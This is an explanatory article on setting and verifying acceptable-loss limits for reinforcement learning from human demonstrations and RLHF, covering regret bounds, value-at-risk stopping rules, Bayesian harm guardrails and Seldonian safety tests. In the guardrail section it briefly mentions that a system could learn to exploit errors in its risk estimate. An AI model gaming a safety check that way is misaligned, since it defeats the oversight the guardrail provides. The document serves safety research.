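If the best policy's standard deviation rises from 2 to 4 while its average stays at 16, the 5% cutoff falls from 12.7 to 9.4. A user whose policy averages 14 with a standard deviation of 2 would now fail on only about 1% of runs, although that policy hasn't changed. If the noise also raised the user's standard deviation to 4, about 13% of runs would fail, half as many as before the noise increased. The preference still lowers the average by 2 points, but the test is less likely to reject it.

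Without randomness, the best policy would return 16 every time and the cutoff would be 16. Any preference that lowered the return by even a fraction of a point would miss the cutoff. The person in the coffee example could not choose a shop one minute farther away if travel times never varied, but could take a much longer detour in a city with unpredictable traffic.

The highway simulation shows how a designer can unintentionally affect the result. The original simulator moves cars predictably, so Tripathi added random changes to their speed and steering. More noise would probably have spread out the best policy's returns and lowered the cutoff.

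The cutoff can also jump when returns do not follow a bell curve. Suppose sheep sometimes run in front of the van, so even the best policy occasionally hits one. Its successful runs return 48 and its collisions return −51. If it hits a sheep on 4% of runs, the 5% cutoff is 48, and an owner who prefers the brick road fails every time. If it hits a sheep on 6% of runs, the cutoff is −51. A policy that hit a sheep on every run would then pass, because its returns would never fall below −51.

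Tripathi calls her threshold "a very strict bound" and hopes to relax it so that more policies can pass. The threshold is strict when the best policy's returns vary little, but it can be extremely lenient when they vary a lot or when the best policy sometimes fails badly.

### Limits that do not depend on luck

A designer can avoid this problem by setting the acceptable loss directly. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes three ways to do so. An option may be acceptable if its expected return is above a fixed number, within a fixed distance of the best, or above a fixed fraction of the best. If the best average is 16, a minimum of 13, a margin of 3 points, and a minimum of 80% of the best would all accept the user with an average of 14. More noise would not change this result if the averages stayed the same.

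A margin of 1 point applied to each decision could add up to a loss of 10 points over ten decisions. A percentage margin depends on where the scale starts. If the designers added 100 points to every return, a 20% margin would grow from 3.2 points to 23.2, even though the policies had not changed.

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, limit the cost of a preference before training. They keep the task reward and subtract a penalty when an action goes against the preference. The penalty on each step is a weight, β, multiplied by a cost between 0 and C. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is less than 1, so the total cost of a run is at most C / (1 − γ). For the policy that is best under the combined reward:

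average task reward lost ≤ β × C / (1 − γ)

The bound holds because this policy scores at least as well on the combined reward as the best task policy does. It can therefore give up task reward only if it avoids at least as much in penalties, and the penalties it can avoid never exceed the right-hand side. If C is 1 and γ is 0.9, an owner who accepts an average loss of 2 points can set β to 0.2.

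This bound holds for any fixed preference whose cost stays between 0 and C. If a system learned the wrong preference from demonstrations, the policy could still lose at most 2 points of task reward on average. Tripathi's procedure lacks this protection because it tests the user's policy only after computing it from the inferred reward.

Wu and colleagues also show when a preference acts only as a tie-breaker. If every state has a single best action, and the limit is smaller than the gap between that action and any alternative, adding the preference does not change the best policy. If two policies tie, any positive weight on the preference can decide between them.

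The bound covers the average, not individual runs. If training does not reach the best combined policy, the shortfall adds to the possible loss. Wu and colleagues used preferences that a designer had specified, so they did not test the method on preferences learned from people.

### Bad choices and bad luck

Discarding low-return runs creates a different problem, because a low return alone doesn't show whether the user chose badly or was unlucky.

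In the worked example, suppose the user follows the same policy every time and all the variation comes from luck. Discarding the 26% of runs below 12.7 would make the data look safer by raising its average from 14 to 14.9. But a system that learned the user's policy from the remaining runs would still average 14, and 26% of its runs would still fall below 12.7.

Filtering can also keep bad choices that happened to work. Suppose the van can take a road that always returns 46 or a path through a field. The path returns 48 when it is clear and −51 when the van hits a sheep, which happens on one run in five. The average for the field is 0.8 × 48 − 0.2 × 51 = 28.2, so the best policy takes the road and the cutoff is 46. If a user always drives through the field, the filter discards the collisions and keeps the other 80% of runs. A system that copied the remaining demonstrations would still hit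 a sheep on one run in five.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes the same problem in systems that learn to imitate runs with high returns. A run may reach its goal by chance even if its actions are arbitrarily bad. In the grid game, the filter seems to have worked because the path around the bomb was more common in the runs that Tripathi discarded. The filter could not have removed that path if the user had taken it every time and usually survived.

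One remedy is to judge the choice separately from the luck. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) treats random events as the actions of an imaginary second player, so a return can be divided between the agent and that player. For the van, choosing the field instead of the road lowers the average return by 46 − 28.2 = 17.8 points. Luck then adds 19.8 points if the field is clear and subtracts 79.2 if there is a sheep. A cutoff on the loss from the choice would treat all the field runs alike, and a limit of 10 points would reject them all. The calculation requires a good estimate of the average return after each action, which may be hard to get in a complex task.

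Another remedy is to keep all the demonstrations and estimate how reliable each person is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) does this by extending maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It models both errors in what a person is aiming for and randomness in their actions, without knowing in advance who the experts are. This preserves the information in failed runs. Tripathi criticizes earlier methods for discarding failed runs, because those runs can improve learning, but her own procedure discards them too.

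### Harms that the total return can hide

A cutoff on total return, like a regret bound, doesn't measure harm separately. In the grid game, a user who crosses one cell of lava to collect the extra point breaks even, apart from the cost of the steps.

Tripathi proposes separate thresholds for individual features as future work. On the highway, collisions, speed and distance from other cars could each have their own limit. Such thresholds might also let a system judge parts of a run, so that it could learn only from a driver's safe stretches. In her CV, Tripathi describes a project from 2022 that removed high-risk segments of demonstrations in a grid and a driving simulation. She reports a lower generalization error than with standard inverse reinforcement learning but gives no figures.

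Separate thresholds would still require the designer to know which features matter. The procedure assumes that the task reward is correct, because that reward determines the best policy, the cutoff and every user's score. Tripathi also assumes that the person knows the environment completely, so any difference between the person's reward and the task reward comes from preference.

If either assumption fails, the test can reject behaviour it should accept. Suppose a driver takes a long detour to avoid a school at closing time, and the designers forgot to include children in the task reward. The test would treat the detour as a preference that sacrifices a lot of reward, and might discard those demonstrations even though they contain the information the designers missed. The "best" policy, which sets the standard, would drive past the school.

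Tripathi favors learning from people because writing a reward by hand is extremely difficult and can lead to catastrophic results. Her test therefore works best when designers can specify the task fully and need demonstrations only to learn a user's style. When the task reward is uncertain, they can't calculate the test's cutoff with confidence.

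## Acceptable as a small loss under most of the rewards a person may have

Tripathi's test requires the true task reward, which designers often don't have. Brown and Niekum's method requires only demonstrations and, because many rewards fit the same demonstrations, calculates a policy's regret under a large sample of plausible rewards. The policy is acceptable if its regret is within the risk limit τ under most of them, where "most" means a share q of the total probability.

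### From demonstrations to a range of regrets

The method gives each candidate reward a posterior probability:

posterior ∝ prior × product over all demonstrated steps of [e^(cQ(s,a)) / Σ e^(cQ(s,b))]

Here a is the action the person took in situation s, and the sum covers every available action b. As before, Q is the expected return of an action under the candidate reward, and c measures how reliably the person picks good actions. If c is 0, the person acts at random.

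There are infinitely many candidate rewards, so Brown and Niekum sample them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of possible rewards in proportion to its posterior probability. In their grid experiments, they ran the walk for 10,000 steps. They discarded the first 100 and then kept every 20th, because neighbouring steps are too similar to count as separate samples.

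For each sampled reward, a program finds the best policy and subtracts the tested policy's average return from the best policy's average return. This gives a list of regrets, one per reward. The tested policy can come from any source, including a programmer who wrote it by hand.

A driving simulation shows why the probabilities matter. Brown and Niekum gave the system one demonstration of 100 steps, in which a car changed lanes at random but never crashed or left the road. They calculated two limits on the regret of each of three policies. For the first, they used the posterior, with q = 95%. For the second, they assumed the worst possible reward and compared only how often the policy and the demonstrator were in each lane or in a collision.

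| Policy | Collisions | Limit from the posterior | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case limit ranks the safe policy last because some possible reward heavily penalizes driving in the right lane. That reward has low posterior probability, since it would not explain why the demonstrator kept steering around other cars.

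### Value-at-risk and the cutoff

Value-at-risk is the loss that is not exceeded in a share q of cases. Here the cases are rewards, weighted by their posterior probability. With N = 1,000 sampled rewards and q = 95%, the obvious estimate is the 950th smallest regret. But a sample may happen to include too few of the rewards under which the policy does badly, and this estimate is too low about half the time. Brown and Niekum therefore use a later position in the sorted list:

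k = ⌈Nq + z√(Nq(1 − q)) − ½⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ, which is 1.645 for δ = 5%. The formula gives 950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5 = 960.8, so k is 961. For q = 99%, k is 995.

Suppose the van's policy has no regret under 900 of the 1,000 sampled rewards, a regret of 2 points under 60 and a regret of 20 points under 40. The 950th smallest regret is then 2 points, and the 961st is 20. An owner with a risk limit of 5 points would accept the policy if the test used the 950th smallest regret, but reject it if the test used the 961st. A policy passes the test using the 961st only if its regret is above the limit under at most 39 of the 1,000 rewards.

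The formula is an approximation and is slightly too lenient here. By the exact binomial calculation for q = 95%, the 961st regret gives 94.0% confidence and the 962nd gives 95.7%, so the cutoff is 38 rewards out of 1,000. This matches the cutoff of 38 bad runs in 1,000 test runs of the van because the arithmetic is identical. For q = 99%, the 995th regret gives 93.4% confidence and the 996th gives 97.1%.

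Such a bound requires at least 59 independent samples at q = 95%. With 58, the largest sampled regret has a 5.1% chance (0.95^58) of being below the true value-at-risk. At q = 99%, the minimum is 299 samples.

A higher q makes this test stricter but makes the cutoff in Tripathi's test more lenient. Here, the error allowance δ covers only the error from drawing a limited number of rewards. With 100,000 samples, the cutoff rises from 3.9% of the rewards to 4.9%. Drawing still more samples can bring it closer to 5%, but only more demonstrations can make the high-regret rewards less probable.

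Value-at-risk also doesn't limit the regret under the remaining rewards. If 30 of the 1,000 rewards gave a regret of 2,000 points, the policy could still pass. Brown and Niekum note that other measures, such as conditional value-at-risk, could replace value-at-risk.

They tested the bound on 200 random grids with eight kinds of terrain. At q = 95%, the bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as high as the true regret 98% of the time. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire gave 143 after one demonstration, although no policy in these grids could have a regret above 10.

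A developer can also search for a policy with a lower value-at-risk. In another small grid, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not how much worse. The policy for the most likely reward crossed some red cells. Brown and Niekum changed that policy one cell at a time to reduce its value-at-risk at q = 99%, and the new policy avoided the red cells.

### Putting regret on a usable scale

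A limit on regret in points means little, because multiplying every reward by ten would multiply regret by ten without changing the best policy. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by making the absolute values of the reward's weights add up to 1. Even then, few people could say whether a regret of 0.13 is acceptable.

Trinh and colleagues express regret as a share of what a random policy would lose:

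normalised regret = (best return − policy's return) / (best return − random policy's return)

If the three average returns are 10, 8 and 2, the normalised regret is (10 − 8) / (10 − 2) = 0.25. The result stays the same if all three returns are ten times larger or 100 points higher. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had suggested dividing the difference between the first two by the best return alone. That gives 0.2 here, but less than 0.02 if every return is 100 points higher.

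Normalised regret can still make a limit look stricter than it is, because the same limit allows more harm when the random policy is worse. If the best delivery policy returns 48 points and a random one returns −2, a limit of 0.1 allows a regret of 5 points. A van that took the best route but hit a sheep on one delivery in 20 would lose 99 / 20 = 4.95 points on average, which is within the limit.

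### When the robot has seen enough

Trinh and colleagues use normalised regret to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations:

1. Collect a demonstration and update the posterior.
2. Find the most probable reward and compute the best policy for it.
3. Sample rewards from the posterior and calculate the policy's normalised regret under each.
4. Sort the results and take the value at position k.
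5. If this value is at most τ, stop. Otherwise, return to step 1.

This procedure tests repeatedly until a policy passes, which usually weakens a guarantee. If the prior and the model of the person are correct, however, the posterior probabilities are valid whenever the robot stops, because the decision to stop uses only data they already include. The allowance for sampling error is less secure, since every new check is another chance to draw an unrepresentative set of rewards.

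If a trusted policy already exists, the robot can instead stop when it is confident of a sufficient improvement:

improvement = (new policy's return − old policy's return) / old policy's return

The robot now needs a lower limit, so it uses the worst 5% of improvements across the sampled rewards. This suits a robot that comes with a safe but mediocre default. However, the percentage improvement, like any percentage of a return, depends on where zero falls on the scale, and it can have the wrong sign. If the old policy returned −5 and the new one −2, the formula would give −60% even though the new policy is better. A margin in points, or one divided by the gap in return between the best and random policies, would avoid this.

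Some preferences are more like a rule, such as never driving through a field, than a reward. For these, *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes inferring a constraint that is, with a chosen level of confidence, at least as strict as the person's real one. The method then tests whether there are enough demonstrations to find a policy that obeys this constraint and still earns a required reward. If there aren't, more demonstrations may justify a looser constraint. The method assumes the demonstrations are optimal.

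### Evidence from simulations and a user study

Trinh and colleagues tested the regret rule in four simulations. Each demonstration was a single action in one situation for the grid and driving tasks, and a whole run for landing a spacecraft and steering around lava. They used q = 95% and limits from 0.1 to 0.5, where 0.5 is halfway between the random policy and the best one.

They compared the rule with two simpler ones. The convergence rule stops when several new demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. The validation rule sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy matches them all.

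The main measure was the F1 score, which equals 1 if the robot always stops when its regret is within the limit and never stops otherwise:

F1 = correct stops / (correct stops + ½ × (wrong stops + missed stops))

In the grid and driving tasks, the regret rule scored close to 1 at every limit and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. Across the simulations, its F1 scores were significantly better than the convergence rule's, but not significantly better than the validation rule's. The convergence rule used fewer demonstrations in the grid and driving tasks, with a median difference of 12%, but it often stopped too early.

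A drawback of F1 for safety is that it gives a wrong stop the same weight as a missed one, although a wrong stop puts an unacceptable policy into use and a missed stop only requires some extra demonstrations. A robot with 95 correct stops, 5 wrong ones and none missed would have an F1 of 0.97.

The rule based on improvement scored between 0.95 and 1. Its scores in the grid and driving tasks fell as the required improvement rose from 20% to 60%, mainly because the robot underestimated good policies and kept asking for demonstrations.

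Trinh and colleagues also calculated how many demonstrations earlier theory would require. For a limit of 0.1 with 95% confidence, they report 1,624,056 under Abbeel and Ng's bound and 3,654,126 under Syed and Schapire's. For a limit of 0.5, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 64,963. These bounds rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value. Brown and Niekum give Abbeel and Ng's version as:

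number of demonstrations ≥ [2d / (ε(1 − γ))²] × log(2d / δ)

Here d is the number of features, ε is the regret limit and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With d = 4, γ = 0.95, δ = 5% and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1,624,056 demonstrations. This figure isn't directly comparable with those based on normalised regret, because ε is in raw reward units. If the best policy scored 10 points more than a random one, a normalised limit of 0.1 would equal 1 point, and the formula would give about 16,000 demonstrations.

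That is still far more data than the Bayesian method used. The older bounds need more partly because they hold for any weights on the known features, without assuming a prior or a particular pattern of human error. In these bounds, each demonstration is also a whole run.

In the user study, 11 people taught a robot in the grid and driving tasks without knowing which stopping rule it was using. The limit on normalised regret was 0.3.

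| | Regret rule | Convergence rule | Validation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: average rating out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant in both tasks, but the difference in ratings was not, so the study doesn't establish that people preferred the resulting policies. With so few participants, it could easily have missed a real difference. People also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, who picked situations at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative examples.

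### Choosing what to ask

A robot can reduce the work further by choosing which demonstrations to request. Brown and colleagues describe a person who places a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the center, anywhere on the table or above a cup. A question is useful when these explanations lead to different answers and a wrong guess would lead to a large loss.

Their method, ActiveVaR, calculates the value-at-risk separately for each situation and asks the person what to do in the one where it is highest. The robot stops asking when the highest value is below the limit. This is stricter than a limit on the average. If a van had a regret of 20 points from one of ten starting cells and none from the others, its average regret would be 2. The policy would meet a limit of 5 on the average but not the same limit on every cell.

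For the table task, Brown and colleagues measured loss as the distance between where the robot would put an object and where the person would, so an owner could set the limit in centimetres rather than reward points. In simulated trials, questions chosen this way led to smaller placement errors than random ones. In a navigation task with barriers, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as chosen ones to bring the worst-case loss close to zero. Trinh and colleagues found a smaller benefit in their grid and driving tasks, with about 13% fewer situations needed.

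The situation with the highest value-at-risk is not always the best one to ask about. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that regret from a starting point may come from a choice further along the route. Suppose the van risks losing 1 point through its choice at the depot and 9 through its choice at a later junction. The total risk is 10 points starting from the depot and 9 starting from the junction, so ActiveVaR asks about the depot, even though 9 of those 10 points come from the junction.

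Bajgar and colleagues instead ask for the demonstration that they expect to reveal most about where the policy is making mistakes. They also prove a limit on the expected number of demonstrations. If no policy yet meets the target, a costly mistake must be reasonably likely in at least one situation, and a demonstration there is expected to provide at least a minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by that minimum gives the limit.

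This is the first such proof for active learning from imperfect demonstrators, but the number of demonstrations it requires is far too high to use for planning. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, c = 4 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 with a posterior probability of 90% could take more than a trillion demonstrations. In a simulation with 100 cells, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited cells reached this target within 50 demonstrations. On a smaller grid where runs could start anywhere, ActiveVaR did about as well as the new method.

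### A limit on each action

People can use a regret bound to approve a whole policy before deployment. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to each action while the system is running. They consider many theories of how the world works, each of which gives an action some probability of causing harm. A guardrail blocks the action if that probability may be too high.

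Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the chance of harm under them is 1%, 4% and 60%, respectively. The weighted average is 4.7%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the action. But if the least likely theory is true, the real chance of harm is 60%.

Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest chance of harm among all plausible theories. They rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction s of the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If s is 4%, all three theories are plausible and the guardrail blocks the action. If s is 10%, the last theory is no longer plausible, so the highest remaining chance of harm is 4% and the guardrail allows the action.

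The guarantee holds if s is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the plausible theories

The guarantee covers every action at every point in time, even if conditions change in ways the true theory describes. The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. If the true theory generates the data, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. With δ = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory always keeps at least a twentieth of its initial probability, which is enough for it to stay on the list.

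With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, s must be below 0.005%, so the guardrail has to account for even very improbable theories. A simpler rule uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. In the example, this is the theory that predicts a 60% chance of harm. But the rule requires independent observations from a fixed source, and the proof doesn't establish how many are enough.

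Bengio and colleagues tried these guardrails in a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. The game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. When s was small, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and both explosions and rewards were rare. When s was close to 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average.

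The experiment also included a guardrail that knew the true theory. With a limit of 10% risk per action, it still allowed many explosions, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Keeping the total risk over 25 actions to at most 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% on each.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. It also assumes that someone has defined harm and that the system can calculate the posterior accurately. Bengio and colleagues treat efficient calculation, approximation errors and excessive caution as open problems. They also warn that a system could learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

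### The prior, the person's reliability and the features

These bounds all depend on assumptions about the person or the world. Suppose an owner prefers either the white road or the brick road by 2 points, and developers want to be 95% sure the owner prefers the white road before the van always takes it. Each time the owner takes the white road, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of e^(2c). The table shows how many demonstrations the developers need if the owner takes the white road every time.

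| Assumed reliability | Prior chance of white: 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | 15 | 26 | 50 |
| c = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| c = 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prior matters less as demonstrations accumulate, unless it gives the true reward zero probability. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior, as do Trinh and colleagues, which treats every combination of feature weights as equally likely. A uniform prior isn't necessarily neutral, because it depends on how designers define the features. If they split "brick" into "red brick" and "grey brick", a uniform prior over the new weights implies different beliefs about the same roads.

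A wrong value of c can be more serious. If developers assume c = 1, they stop after two demonstrations and calculate a 2% chance that the owner prefers brick. If the owner's true c is 0.1, the correct figure is 40%.

Brown and Niekum found the same problem in a grid where the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. Their bound was accurate when c was above 1 and no higher than 10, but with c = 50 it often underestimated the regret. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations. A lower c is safer but makes the bound looser, so the robot asks for more help.

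Trinh and colleagues varied the share of suboptimal demonstrations. At least 95% of the time, the robot correctly judged whether it had seen enough demonstrations, until about 30% of them were suboptimal. The rate of wrong stops exceeded 5% once about 20% were suboptimal. In the user study, people's actions were suboptimal 14% of the time in the grid and 8% in the driving task, both within the range where the method worked well.

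However, people's mistakes are often systematic. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, and that psychological research contradicts both assumptions. An owner might avoid a road with unpredictable traffic even though it is faster on average. A robot that assumes the owner is neutral about risk would conclude that the owner dislikes something else about the road.

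Learning the person's habits and their reward from the same behaviour doesn't solve this. Skalse and Abate cite proofs that a system that looks for the simplest combination of habits and reward that explains the behaviour can always settle on a badly wrong one. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating c in a calibration stage before the demonstrations. If the person performs a task whose reward is already known, their mistakes are visible. This works only if the estimate carries over to the new task, where the person may be more or less reliable.

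The bound also covers only the features that the designers included. Suppose the hospital robot's features describe how quickly it lifts a patient and where it sets them down, but not how hard it grips. None of the sampled rewards can then penalize a painful grip, so a policy that hurts patients could have almost no regret under any of them. More demonstrations would lower the calculated limit on regret without reducing the harm.

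Posterior probabilities can't reveal the missing feature, because they always add up to 100% across the candidates, even if all of them fit badly. Developers can check whether the most probable reward predicts new demonstrations well. If nurses regularly choose a slower lift that scores lower under that reward, the model may be missing something they care about. But if every demonstrated lift is both gentle and quick, this check won't detect the problem.

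## Acceptable as average harm below a limit, checked by a safety test

Developers can test the finished policy instead of calculating a bound from a prior and a model of human error. They choose a measure of harm, run the policy on held-out data, and approve it only if a cautious estimate of its average harm is below the limit. The test works the same way however they trained the policy.

In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed a general framework for such guarantees. They call algorithms that meet the framework's requirements Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A later version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. Chittepu and colleagues have since applied the framework to language models in a method called high-confidence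 RLHF (HC-RLHF).

### What the user specifies

The user of a Seldonian algorithm supplies a measure of harm, a risk limit τ and an error allowance δ. The designer must then ensure that:

P(average harm of the returned policy ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the draw of the data. Users only have to recognise harm when it happens, for example by marking the runs in which the van hit a sheep, and don't need to know in advance which policies are harmful. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents an earlier algorithm that lets users set a minimum for performance in the same way, with a chance of at most δ of returning a policy below it.

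A common alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm from the score that the algorithm maximizes. The user must then choose a weight for the penalty, and Thomas and colleagues argue that a limit is easier to choose. In their example, an employer predicts the aptitude of job applicants from their résumés and wants the average prediction error to be similar for two groups. Ordinary linear regression favours one group by 0.67 points on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. This happens even when the algorithm has unlimited data and isn't told which group each applicant belongs to.

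Reducing this gap to 0.1 requires a penalty weight of about 4.9. Half that weight leaves the gap well above 0.1, and twice that weight makes the predictions less accurate than they need to be. Thomas and colleagues found these values by simulating 1,000 datasets, which a real employer could not do. But an employer can understand a limit of 0.1, because it is in the same units as the predictions.

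Even a large weight doesn't protect against a small, unrepresentative dataset in which an unfair rule looks fair by chance.

### Separating the choice from the test

Thomas and colleagues' algorithms follow four steps:

1. Divide the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate that should perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's average harm.
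4. If the bound is at most τ, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The second part must not be used to choose the candidate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that picking the best-performing policy among those that look safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated.

Suppose developers have 20 candidates, each with a true average harm of 0.05, above the limit of 0. The measured averages vary independently with a standard error of 0.1, and a candidate passes if its measured average is below −0.165. Each candidate has a 1.6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 27%. If the developers instead pick the best-looking candidate and test it once on new data, its chance of passing is 1.6%.

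Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on the records of 43,303 students, predicting their university grades from entrance exams. According to *AI Safety*, UMass Amherst's page about the research, three standard algorithms disadvantaged women, with a gap of about 0.3 grade points between the average errors for men and women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the gap within a limit of 0.05, with δ = 5%, and always found a solution.

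They also simulated the treatment of type 1 diabetes, with a policy that set the insulin dose before each meal. They measured harm by the prevalence of dangerously low blood sugar and set the limit at the average harm of the current treatment. A standard algorithm often chose treatments that increased harm, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. Stanford News reported in *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* that the researchers were not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

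### Safe RLHF

Developers of a language model can learn the measure of harm from human judgments. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then had people rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer may rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. People agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

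Dai and colleagues used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The safe and unsafe labels train the cost model to score harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below it. Over three rounds of training, the cost models matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more harmful 74% to 76% of the time, and of whether an answer was safe 85% to 96% of the time.

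Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues found this hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, so the model meets a limit of 0 despite the harmful answer.

Training then maximizes:

average reward − λ × (average cost − τ)

The penalty weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit τ and falls while it is below. Users choose τ, and training finds the weight. Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Moderate weights improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, people marked 2.5% of answers as harmful, down from 53%.

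Later work has kept the limit on average cost and changed how training enforces it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the changing λ. Many proofs cover only an average over all the training steps, but developers deploy the model from the last step. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same limit, with a threshold the user sets, to test a new training algorithm.

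Safe RLHF doesn't give the probability that the finished model meets the limit τ on new prompts. Training that aims for an average cost of exactly τ could easily end slightly above it.

### From the limit to the cutoff

HC-RLHF adds a test of the finished model. Developers give it m held-out prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and calculate the average cost x̄ and the standard deviation s. The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

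upper bound = x̄ + t × s / √m

Here t is the value that a variable with Student's t distribution, with m − 1 degrees of freedom, stays below with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 5% and a large sample, it is about 1.65. The model passes if the upper bound is at most τ, which gives the cutoff for the observed average:

x̄ ≤ τ − t × s / √m

Suppose the limit is 0, and a model has an average cost of −0.30 with a standard deviation of 2.

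| Test cases | δ | Cutoff for the average | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | −0.165 | −0.135 | Passes |
| 100 | 5% | −0.332 | +0.032 | Fails |
| 400 | 0.1% | −0.311 | +0.011 | Fails |

The observed average is the same in every row. The cutoff is lower with fewer cases, because the average is less certain, and with a smaller δ, because the owner demands more certainty.

The last step of the published algorithm compares the upper bound on cost with 0 instead of τ. This makes no difference when τ is 0. But if τ were −4, a model with an upper bound of −1 would pass even though −1 is over the limit. For the stated guarantee to hold, developers have to subtract τ from each cost first.

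A model that only just met the limit in training would usually fail this test. Chittepu and colleagues therefore train it under a stricter limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

K is the sum of two margins. The first is 4t / √(number of answers in a training batch), and the second is 2t / √(number of test cases). The multipliers 4 and 2 allow for repeated evaluation on the same data during training, which can make a model look safer than it is.

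With 128 answers in a batch, 4,000 test cases and δ = 10%, K is about 0.5. If the standard deviation is 2, training pushes the average cost about 1 point below the limit, while the test requires a margin of only 0.04 points. The larger margin makes the model likely to pass, but it may rule out more helpful models that would also have passed.

### The proof and its assumption

The guarantee follows from the validity of the upper bound. Suppose the algorithm returns a model whose true average harm is above τ. The model passed the test, so the upper bound on its average harm was at most τ, which is below the true average. A valid upper bound is too low with probability at most δ, so the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ.

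The argument works for any training method, as long as training did not use the test data. It also requires independent test cases and prompts like those the model will receive in use.

Student's bound is exact only if the average cost of the test cases follows a normal distribution. This is often a good approximation for large samples, but rare, severe harms can make it a poor one. Suppose one answer in 200 has a cost of 20 and all the others have a cost of −0.05. The true average is about 0.05, which is over a limit of 0. There is a 13% chance that 400 test cases include none of the costly answers, in which case the observed average is −0.05, the standard deviation is 0, and the model passes. The chance of approving this model is therefore 13%, even though the developers chose δ = 5%.

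Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian, and by that definition HC-RLHF is one too. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range for the costs:

upper bound = x̄ + range × √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

If costs lie between −10 and 10, with 400 test cases and δ = 5%, the cutoff is −1.22 under Hoeffding's inequality and −0.165 under Student's bound. A model with an observed average of −0.30 would need about 6,700 test cases to pass under Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 123 under Student's bound. Developers who used Hoeffding's inequality would therefore reject many safe models unless they had a lot of data.

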